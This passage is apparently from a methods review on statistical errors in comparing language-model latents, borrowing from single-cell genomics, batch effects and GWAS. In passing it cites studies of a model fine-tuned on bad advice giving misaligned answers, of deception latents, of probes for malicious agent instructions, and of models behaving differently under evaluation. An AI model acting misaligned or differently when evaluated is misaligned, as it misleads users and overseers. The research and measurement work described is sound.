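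Some of the failures may be due to the removal test itself. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should strongly affect the linked token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, but in the larger one the check often failed. The researchers also added each latent where it was normally inactive, and 30% of the 405 latents failed both this test and the removal test.

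The nulls were weak, by the paper's own account. None scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, so almost any reasonable test would have rejected them. They were also random directions, which can't reveal that a link depends on one article. Another 191 latents had too little data for the removal test, and 118 of those were linked to the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". That token appeared 140 times in the text used to find the links, always in the same article, and never in the text used for the removal test.

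A null can also expose a measure that has nothing to do with the claim. The same paper tests maps that are meant to translate one model's activations into another's. It compares judging them by the accuracy of their predictions with judging them by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of how similar two sets of activations are. When the researchers randomly rotated a good map, its predictions became worse than guessing the average, but CKA stayed at 0.61. Rotating the map cannot change CKA, because CKA is calculated from the two sets of activations without using the map.

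### When every difference is significant

With enough data, even a valid p-value stops being useful, because very small differences become significant. Suppose a latent is active on 1.00% of tokens in one set of text and 1.02% in another. With 200,000 tokens in each set, the difference is about 0.6 standard errors, and p is about 0.5. With 20 million tokens in each, it is 6.3 standard errors, and p is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, which passes a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. This calculation treats tokens as independent, but small differences also become significant when documents are the unit of analysis, if there are enough of them.

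Two sets of text almost always differ in some respect, so the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is false for nearly every latent. With enough text, a test will reject nearly all of these hypotheses. Controlling the FDR doesn't filter out differences that are too small to matter, because those differences are real.

A better approach is to choose the smallest difference that would matter, $\delta$, and test whether the true difference $\Delta_j$ is larger:

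$$H_0: |\Delta_j| \leq \delta, \qquad z_j = \frac{|\hat{\Delta}_j| - \delta}{\text{SE}(\hat{\Delta}_j)}$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_j$ is the estimated difference for latent $j$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points, the latent above will fail the test no matter how much text the researcher adds, because its true difference is only 0.02 points. DESeq2, edgeR and limma all offer tests of this kind.

This is stricter than testing against zero and then dropping small estimates. Suppose a latent has an estimated difference of 0.11 points with a standard error of 0.02. The estimate is 5.5 standard errors from zero and above the minimum of 0.1, so the latent would pass both steps. But the estimate is only half a standard error above the minimum, so the true difference could easily be smaller than 0.1.

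*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a simulated physics experiment in which a program compares the charge entering and leaving a process to detect an unseen particle. Testing whether the difference was zero gave false alarms when the measuring device was off by 2.5% or 5%. Requiring a difference of at least 6% removed the false alarms, and the program still estimated a large missing charge of 1.200 as 1.192. However, it also missed real particles carrying 2.5% or 5% of the charge, even though these differences were 16 and 31 standard errors from zero.

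Researchers comparing texts could choose $\delta$ by measuring how much latents differ between two sets of the same kind, such as honest answers from two sources. Those differences show how much text varies for reasons unrelated to honesty, and they don't shrink to zero as the sets grow. Researchers should choose $\delta$ before the main comparison, since someone who knows the results can pick a $\delta$ that keeps a favourite latent.

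Requiring a minimum effect size doesn't fix an invalid p-value, however. In the melanoma data, genes with larger estimated fold changes were more likely to be called significant after Li and colleagues shuffled the labels, so keeping only genes with large effects could have made the list worse.

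## Counting independent samples

A standard error depends on the number of independent samples, which is easy to overcount. A single-cell study might measure 50,000 cells from ten people, five with a disease and five without. The cells describe those ten people in detail, but a claim about the disease has only ten independent samples behind it.

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than half of published experiments in some fields of biology contain it. Researchers who compare latents make the same mistake if they count tokens as independent samples.

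### What another cell is worth

Cells from one person share that person's genes and environment, so they resemble each other more than cells from different people do. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if cells from the same person are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. When $n$ cells come in groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

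$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Suppose ten people contribute 500 cells each and the correlation between cells from the same person, $\rho$, is 0.1. The 5,000 cells then carry about as much information as 98 independent cells. Doubling the number of cells per person raises that number only to 99, while doubling the number of people raises it to 196.

A test that counts all 5,000 cells as independent samples underestimates the standard error by a factor of about seven. If the two groups do not differ, the test will still give p < 0.05 about 78% of the time.

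### Two ways to account for donors

The simpler fix, pseudobulk, adds up or averages each gene's counts over all of a donor's cells of one type. The researcher then runs an ordinary test with one value per donor.

The other fix is a mixed model, which keeps the individual cells but gives each donor a term of their own:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

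Here $y_{ij}$ is a gene's expression in cell $j$ of donor $i$, $x_i$ is the donor's group, and $\beta_1$ is the difference between groups. The random effect $u_i$ is how much the donor differs from others in the same group, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation between that donor's cells. Their variances, $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, determine $\rho$.

Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated data with no difference between groups, using variation estimated from real cells. The table gives the share of tests with p < 0.05, which should be 5%. MAST is a widely used program for single-cell data.

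| Method | 5 people per group, 50 cells each | 5 people, 500 cells | 40 people, 50 cells | 40 people, 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, cells treated as independent | 56% | 86% | 56% | 89% |
| MAST, after removing differences between people | 64% | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| MAST with a random effect for each person | 6.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Pseudobulk, averages | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
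| Pseudobulk, sums | 3.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Adding people did not help the first method, because how far off its standard error is depends on the number of cells per person. Removing the differences between people beforehand did not work either, because the standard error should include those differences and the test still counted every cell as an independent sample.

Extra cells make each person's measurement more precise, but in Zimmerman and colleagues' simulations, going beyond 100 cells per person added little power once there were more than 20 people. Real data may need more cells. *Precision and Accuracy in Quantitative Measurement of Gene Expression* examined 23 data sets and found reasonably accurate results only for cell types with at least 500 cells.

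### False discoveries in real cells

*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets from real experiments. In each data set, a laboratory had measured the same type of purified cells both individually and in bulk, where RNA from many cells is sequenced together. Each method was judged by how well its ranking of genes agreed with the bulk results, and the six best were all pseudobulk methods.

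To find out why, they ran the same pseudobulk programs on individual cells, and then on random groups that mixed cells from different donors. The advantage disappeared both times, so it came from grouping cells by donor.

The false positives of the cell-level methods tended to be highly expressed genes, for which ignoring donors underestimated the variance most. In one data set, the laboratory had added the same amounts of synthetic RNA to every cell's sample, so these RNAs should not have differed between groups. Cell-level methods still reported many of the abundant ones as different.

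Squair and colleagues also split untreated samples into two random groups. Cell-level methods found hundreds of "differentially expressed" genes between them. These genes were over-represented in hundreds of functional categories, so they could easily have been mistaken for a coherent biological result.

*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* argues that treating bulk data as the truth favours pseudobulk, since both mainly detect differences in averages. A gene could keep the same average while changing from moderate activity in all cells to high activity in half of them. This is a fair criticism of how the methods were ranked, but the synthetic RNAs and random splits reveal false discoveries without bulk data.

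In a final experiment, the team compared cells from the spinal cords of injured and uninjured mice. A Wilcoxon test on individual cells found 48 differentially expressed genes and a pseudobulk test found 16, with four in common. The team then took 19 genes that only one of the tests had found and measured them directly in tissue. The measurements confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk test, but only three of the 13 from the Wilcoxon test. The Wilcoxon test, which Li and colleagues recommended for large groups of samples, failed here because it treated each cell as an independent sample.

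### An Alzheimer's study, reanalysed

Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, reanalysed an influential 2019 paper by Mathys and colleagues, the first single-nucleus RNA-seq study of Alzheimer's disease. The 2019 study covered about 80,000 cells from the brains of 48 people, half of whom had signs of the disease.

Treating cells as independent gave 14,274 differentially expressed genes at an FDR of 5%. Pseudobulk analysis of the same processed data gave 26, a 549-fold reduction. But Mathys and colleagues had also required genes to pass a mixed model, which left 1,031, so the reduction from their published findings is about 40-fold.

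The cell-level and pseudobulk analyses gave largely similar estimates of how much each gene differed (their fold changes had a correlation of 0.87), but different estimates of how certain the difference was.

In the original results, the number of genes found in each cell type correlated almost perfectly with the number of cells, even for the list of 1,031 genes. Murphy and colleagues then shuffled the patients between groups 100 times. The cell-level test still found many genes, again mostly in the cell types with the most cells. Pseudobulk showed neither pattern.

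The 26 genes are not a reliable final list either. When Murphy and colleagues removed low-quality cells more strictly, pseudobulk gave 16 genes, only two of which were among the 26 for the same cell type. With just 48 people, the study may also have too little power to confirm many real differences.

### Which fix loses more power?

Zimmerman and colleagues preferred mixed models to pseudobulk. Pseudobulk's false positive rate was below the allowed 5%, so it was stricter than necessary, and it lost more power when some donors had many more cells than others. Simple pseudobulk gives each donor's average equal weight, even though an average over 20 cells is much noisier than one over 2,000.

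Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, repeated the simulations with some genes that really differed and compared the methods at equal false-positive rates. At a rate of 5%, pseudobulk with averages detected over 90% of the real differences, more than any other method.

In a reply to Murphy and Skene, Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) objected that a researcher with real data may not know which p-value threshold would bring an overly strict test's false positive rate to exactly 5%. They also pointed out that, in theory, a mixed model's estimate is at least as precise as pseudobulk's, and that the two are equally precise only when every donor has the same number of cells. But they agreed that the difference in power is small in practice.

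An independent comparison of 18 methods, *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, found that both approaches reduce false discoveries and that pseudobulk does better overall. Pseudobulk is also much faster, which matters for a search through 32,768 latents. The best mixed models that Squair and colleagues tried took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type, while pseudobulk took minutes.

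The same choice can change the result of an AI evaluation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the factual correctness of comments by GPT-5.2 and by the top-rated human reviewer of each scientific paper. Averaging the comments on each paper gave p = 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual comments gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater power. But the model included only a baseline for each paper, which assumes that the gap between the two reviewers is the same for every paper. If the gap varies, the mixed model's p-value is too small.

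### Tokens, documents and templates

In a language model, a document's tokens are like a donor's cells. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that a model's activations are strongly correlated with the recent context, so nearby tokens are far from independent. Suppose a researcher has 100 documents of 200 tokens each, and a latent's activations have a within-document correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is

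$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} = \frac{20{,}000}{20.9} \approx 957$$

The true standard error is then about 4.6 times as large as the one from a token-level test. With this correction, the earlier difference between 1.00% and 1.02% of 20 million tokens would be about 1.4 standard errors instead of 6.3, and p would be about 0.17.

The correlation varies between latents, and researchers can estimate it from stored activations. A latent for legal language may be active throughout a contract and inactive in most other documents, while a latent for commas should vary much less between documents. Token-level tests will therefore exaggerate the evidence most for latents that follow a document's topic or tone. For example, the 140 appearances of "Townsend" in one article are only one observation of how articles differ.

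The equivalent of pseudobulk is to give each document one value per latent, such as the latent's average activation or whether it was active at all. Carlson does this, as do Jiang and colleagues.

Documents can also share a source. If 100 prompts come from five templates, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 15 independent prompts. A permutation test also has to assign labels to whole templates. With ten templates, five in each group, there are only 252 ways to do this, so no latent can get a p-value below about 0.004.

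### Clustered errors in practice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sqrt{\sum_c \sum_i \sum_j (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The terms with $i = j$ give the ordinary standard error, and the others add the effect of correlations within groups. Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective number:

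| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six pairs from each of 200 contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider but didn't change how the models ranked.

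Few interpretability papers do anything like this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that experiments intervening on a model's internals usually report a single estimate. *evalci* (2026) makes a similar complaint about language model evaluations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is one exception, because it counts each distinct prompt as one independent sample. In one experiment, 5,200 answers came from only eight prompts. In another, with 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, a model fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time (95% interval 21.3–34.6%). Treating the answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about two percentage points on each side.

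Counting by prompt also changed the estimate, which was 23.0% when averaged over individual answers. Eight of the prompts had 50 answers per training run and the other 75 had four, so the eight supplied more than half of the answers. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to weight prompts or answers equally.

Sometimes the right unit to resample is less obvious. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compares a model's representations of mathematical structures in pairs. The 101 structures form 5,050 pairs, but each structure appears in 100 of them, so Gangloff resamples structures rather than pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) resamples matched prompts. It gives no resampling interval for a condition with only one pair of prompts, because running the same prompts again adds no independent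 evidence.

Clustered methods can fail when there are few clusters. In Zimmerman and colleagues' simulations, one method that relies on a similar standard error gave about 11% false positives with five people per group and about 5.5% with 40. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 items with 84 answers each. For one effect, the standard test gave p = 0.025 and a cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The paper keeps the smaller value as its main result because 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction and a few unstable ones had inflated the bootstrap p-value. That explanation is plausible, but with 20 items and a rare outcome, neither p-value is very reliable.

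### The unit depends on the claim

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Claims about latents vary in the same way:

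| Claim about a deception latent | What to count |
|---|---|
| It is more active on these 100 deceptive answers than on these 100 honest ones | Nothing: for fixed texts, this is a calculation without sampling error |
| It is more active when this model answers these prompts deceptively | Generated answers, within each prompt |
| It is more active on deceptive text of this kind | Documents, or templates or authors if documents share them |
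| This model has a direction for deception that does not depend on one SAE | SAE training runs, as well as documents |
| Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens it | Fine-tuning runs |
| Language models in general have such a direction | Models, or model families if several models share an origin |

A confidence interval covers only the variation that the researcher sampled. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a probe that detects malicious instructions given to computer-using agents. It resamples 20 whole task runs because the steps within a run are not independent, and states that the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training the probe, splitting the data and choosing the attack templates. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) warns that its intervals do not extend to other models, data sets or families of prompts.

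Evidence about one model is enough to monitor that model, but many studies compare one original model with one fine-tuned version and draw conclusions about the fine-tuning data. Zimmerman and colleagues describe the same design in biology, comparing one patient with one healthy person, and point out that such data cannot show how much people vary. Using more documents gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the two models, but only repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds can show how much of that difference would recur.

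## Differences that come from a confounder

A difference between two groups can come from something other than the property being studied, even with valid p-values, enough independent samples and a successful replication. Suppose all the deceptive answers in a data set come from one website and all the honest ones from another. If the first website uses more bullet points, a latent for bullet points will separate the two groups, including on new answers from the same websites. The website is a confounder because it differs between the groups and also affects the measurement.

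Differences in how laboratories process samples and differences in people's ancestry are two especially common confounders in genomics. Both have led to prominent findings that later lost support.

### Species or sequencing batch?

Laboratories rarely process all their samples at once. Measurements made on different days, on different machines or with different lots of chemicals also differ for reasons unrelated to biology. These differences, which geneticists call batch effects, can affect thousands of genes together.

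In 2014, the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a project to study how the mouse genome works, compared gene expression in 13 tissues from humans and mice. Earlier studies had found that a human liver resembles a mouse liver more than other human organs. The consortium's samples instead clustered mainly by species. If true, this would have raised doubts about using mice to study human disease.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used identifiers in the raw data to work out which samples the laboratory had sequenced together. The 26 samples came from five batches. Two batches contained only human samples, two contained only mouse samples, and one contained both.

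Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the clustering by species. After they ran ComBat, a program that estimates how each batch shifts each gene's measured expression and removes the shift, the samples clustered mainly by tissue. None of their other choices, such as which genes to leave out, changed the result nearly as much.

Because species and batch nearly coincided, removing the batch effect also removed most of the difference between species, so this reanalysis does not prove that tissue matters more than species. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man therefore call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong" and base their case for clustering by tissue on earlier studies. They also admit that they found clustering by tissue more intuitive and would have trusted most reasonable analyses that supported it.

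### Why correction cannot replace balance

A simple model of one gene's expression $y$ shows what goes wrong when group and batch coincide:

$$y = \alpha + \beta g + \gamma b + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people, $b$ is 1 for the second batch and 0 for the first, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If all the patients are in the second batch and all the healthy people in the first, $g$ and $b$ are equal for every sample. The data then determine only the sum $\beta + \gamma$. If expression differs by 3 units, the disease could account for all 3, or the batch could, or the disease could add 5 while the batch subtracts 2. All three explanations fit the data equally well. More samples give a more precise estimate of the sum, but no algorithm can separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$ without outside information.

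Most designs are only partly confounded. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, derive an effective sample size for comparing two groups, A and B:

$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

where $n_{iA}$ and $n_{iB}$ are the numbers of samples from each group in batch $i$. The variance of the estimated difference is proportional to $1/\nu$. With 20 samples per group and two batches, the layout makes a large difference:

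| Group A (batch 1, batch 2) | Group B (batch 1, batch 2) | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
| 18, 2 | 2, 18 | 3.6 |
| 20, 0 | 0, 20 | 0 |

A batch that contains only one group adds nothing to $\nu$. In the mouse ENCODE data, only one batch contained both species, so only that batch could help separate the effect of species from the effect of batch.

When researchers know the batches, they can include batch as a covariate, an extra variable in the model that tests each gene. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls this a one-step method. Two-step methods first produce a corrected data set and then test it as if there had been no batches, which is convenient but can make the results look far too certain. In the 18-and-2 layout, a two-step method that preserves group differences gives the same estimate as the one-step method, but the second step calculates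 the standard error as if $\nu$ were 10 instead of 3.6. If the groups do not differ, about 24% of the tests still give p < 0.05. Adding samples in the same proportions does not lower this rate.

Nygaard and colleagues found a real example in a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. Correcting the data with ComBat and then testing gave 2,011 differentially expressed genes at an FDR of 5%, whereas including batch in the test gave 11. They also suggest checking an analysis by replacing the measurements with random numbers, keeping the layout, and running the whole analysis again. When they did this with an example from ComBat's documentation, the test statistics were still too large.

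Correcting for batch effects also risks removing real biology. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, point out that any correction will remove some, and propose a method that limits this risk. *Exposome influences* (2026), a review of research on chemical exposure and Alzheimer's disease, recommends starting with experimental design, by randomizing samples and measuring the same reference material in every batch, and using statistical correction as a complement.

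### Ancestry and height

In genome-wide association studies, ancestry can confound results in the same way as a batch. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans partly because of their diet. Any variant more common in the north will then be associated with height, even if it doesn't affect height.

The standard fix for confounding by ancestry is to add the first ten or so principal components as covariates. These components are the main patterns of genetic variation among the participants, and they often follow geography. Including them means the study mostly compares people of similar ancestry. This works best when the sample is large enough to estimate the patterns well.

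Several studies had concluded that natural selection made northern Europeans taller. Most relied on effect sizes from the GIANT consortium, which combined 79 studies with 253,288 people. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier et al., 2019) repeated the analyses with effect sizes from 336,474 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank. The two sets of effect sizes were largely consistent, with a genetic correlation of 0.94, but the predicted differences between European populations were much smaller with the UK Biobank set.

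One of the tests checked whether variants that increase height have recently become more common in Britain. It measured the correlation between a score for recent selection and the strength of each variant's association with height. The correlation was 0.078 (p ≈ $10^{-65}$) with GIANT's data and −0.009 (p = 0.08) with UK Biobank's.

The errors in GIANT were tiny for each variant but tended to be in the same direction, so they added up over many thousands of variants. Variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to get estimates that were too high. Sohail and colleagues reproduced this pattern in UK Biobank by including people of diverse ancestry and leaving out the principal components. Results based only on variants that passed the genome-wide threshold were more consistent between the two sources, so most of the error came from the many weak associations.

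A separate analysis, *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (2019), reached the same conclusion and warned that the usual corrections may not be enough for studies that add up many small effects. Comparing siblings is safer because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) used this method and still found a weak sign of selection for height, with a correlation of 0.012 (95% interval 0.003–0.020), compared with 0.022 from an ordinary analysis. Selection may therefore have had some effect, but the evidence is much weaker than it first seemed.

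### Confounders that nobody recorded

Researchers can't include a covariate they never measured. But a hidden factor that affects many genes leaves a shared pattern in the data, which surrogate variable analysis tries to recover. Leek and Storey (2007) introduced the method in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*. It adds estimated factors $s_{kj}$ to the model for gene $i$ in sample $j$:

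$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + \beta_i g_j + \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\, s_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is expression, $\mu_i$ is the gene's baseline, $g_j$ is the sample's group, $e_{ij}$ is random error, and $\lambda_{ik}$ is how strongly factor $k$ affects the gene. The method has four steps:

1. Remove the difference between groups from each gene, and look for patterns in what remains that are stronger than chance would produce.
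2. Find the genes that follow each pattern.
3. Go back to the original data for those genes and estimate the factor from them. This allows the factor to be correlated with the group.
4. Include the estimated factors as covariates when testing each gene.

In 1,000 simulated studies with one hidden factor, the estimated factor had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The simulation assigned the hidden factor at random, but one chance imbalance affects many genes. Without correction for the hidden factor, the p-values of genes unaffected by the group variable were therefore often shifted together, too small if the factor happened to be correlated with the group variable and too large otherwise.

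Negative controls are genes or other measurements that the condition under study should not affect, so a difference in them suggests a confounder. *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data* describes a version of surrogate variable analysis that uses known controls. In a fully confounded design, even good controls can show only that the batches differ, not how much the batch changed each of the other genes.

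These methods also apply to searches through latents. A balanced design would have the same model answer the same prompts both honestly and deceptively, in the same format and at similar length. Document length and source can serve as covariates. Surrogate variables can be estimated from the latents themselves, though a pattern shared by many latents may be part of deception rather than a confounder. Latents for punctuation could serve as negative controls. If many of them differed between the honest and deceptive sets, that would suggest that the sets differ in style.

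### Latents for reasoning, or for its vocabulary

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a likely confounder of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Several earlier studies looked for "reasoning" latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. The solutions contain reasoning, but they also contain phrases such as "wait", "first, I need to" and "let's break down". Reasoning and style are almost fully confounded in this design, because nearly all the text that contains reasoning is also written in this style.

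Unlike the consortium with its mice, a researcher who works with text can easily create the missing combinations:

| | Typical reasoning phrases | Few such phrases |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Step-by-step solutions | Paraphrased solutions |
| **No reasoning** | Web text with inserted phrases | Ordinary web text |

Contrastive selection compares only the top left cell with the bottom right. Ma and colleagues did this in 22 configurations that differed in model, layer, reasoning data and ranking method. They split the texts into 64-token pieces and recorded each latent's highest activation in each piece. In most configurations they ranked the latents by Cohen's d and kept the top 100.

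For each of these candidates, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of them, usually three tokens, into web text in several ways, measured the change in activation, and used the strongest effect. In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates responded.

That range includes effects as small as a Cohen's d of 0.2. Between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect (0.8 or more). In additional runs on the older Gemma 2 models, as few as 43% responded at all, and at most 8% showed a large effect.

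Chance can't explain these figures. With 500 texts in each condition, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero, so trying eight kinds of insertion would produce few false positives. A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues describe no control with random tokens. Putting odd words at the start of a text is often the most effective method, and it might raise some latents' activations whatever the words are.

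Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, then examined 248 of the main configurations' candidates that had not responded. It guessed what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent to at least half its highest level on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that should reduce the activation to below 5% of that level. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and it classified none of the latents as a genuine reasoning feature.

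One latent, for example, responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in a list of steps. It was active on a text about wrapping china plates separately for packing, but not on a reworded calculation of the time between 10:30 and noon.

### Is the test too strict?

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, to stay inactive on reasoning phrases in other text, and to remain stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. They call this definition intentionally strict. A useful latent could easily fail it, for example by responding to both reasoning and its typical phrases, even if it tracked reasoning well in normal text.

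Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Instructions for crossing a mountain pass or packing china set out a plan, so a latent for planning should respond to them even though they contain no mathematics. Some paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning. One original describes how the writer thought about recent progress in AI before choosing an answer, while its paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A latent that tracks deliberation should be less active on the paraphrase.

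The search is also adversarial, with up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so many ordinary latents might fail it. Running the same procedure on latents for simpler concepts, such as dogs or French text, would show how often it rejects a good latent.

Other evidence in the paper does not depend on the strict definition. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents from each of the two reasoning data sets had only 11 to 32 in common. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so there is some common signal, but a latent for reasoning in general should rank high in both. Most of the candidates seem to reflect the topic or style of one data set.

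The experiments therefore give good reason not to call a latent a reasoning feature just because contrastive selection found it. They do not show that language models lack representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues say that the relevant information could be spread over many latents, or mixed with the phrases that usually accompany it.

### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might represent the word "wait" more readily than the reasoning around it. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

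$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first part is a cue that always has the same direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ and strength $a$. The second part is the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It has overall strength $b$ and is spread randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to the cue.

Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions. Minimizing the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activity then has a simple solution. Each coordinate moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and those smaller than $\lambda/2$ become exactly zero. The cue is one large coordinate and mostly survives. The content consists of many coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows. The expected squared size of the content that survives is at most

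$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. Content keeps about 50% if it is spread over four directions and about 1% if it is spread over 100. The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep only a small part of the content if they have few active latents and the content has many directions.

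The argument assumes that the content shares no direction across texts. If every reasoning text also shared a direction for "working through a problem", that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The theorem therefore describes what happens if reasoning has no single direction, but it gives no evidence about whether that is true. It also analyses a fixed, ideal dictionary, while a real SAE learns its directions and can devote some to content that recurs often. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, which is fair.

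### How a crosscoder creates false differences

Comparing two models on the same text is a balanced design in one respect, since neither model can differ because of its input. But the shared dictionary of a crosscoder can still create differences. Each latent $j$ has one activation $z_j$ and two directions, one for each model. For an original (base) model and a version fine-tuned for conversation (chat), the standard training procedure minimizes

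$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)\right]$$

where $m$ stands for base or chat. If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, researchers call the latent "chat-only" and may conclude that fine-tuning created the concept.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways the penalty can make this conclusion false. One is complete shrinkage, which can occur when a concept exists in both models but contributes less to the base model. The penalty shortens each direction, much as it shrinks the coordinates in Ma and colleagues' model. If a concept contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each, the results are 0.8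 and zero, so the concept wrongly appears to be missing from the base model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate latents have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, traces this tendency to adding the lengths of the two models' directions separately. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one vector, the shared latent's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

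### Checking with latent scaling

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a method called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and measures how much of it is present in each model:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, z_j(x_i)\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i^m\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a piece of text and $\mathbf{y}_i^m$ is one part of model $m$'s activation on it. A ratio near zero means that the base model really lacks the latent. The team calculates the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part that it failed to reconstruct. A high ratio for the unreconstructed part indicates complete shrinkage, because the concept is present in the base model's activation but the crosscoder missed it. A high ratio for the reconstructed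 part indicates latent decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept in the base model.

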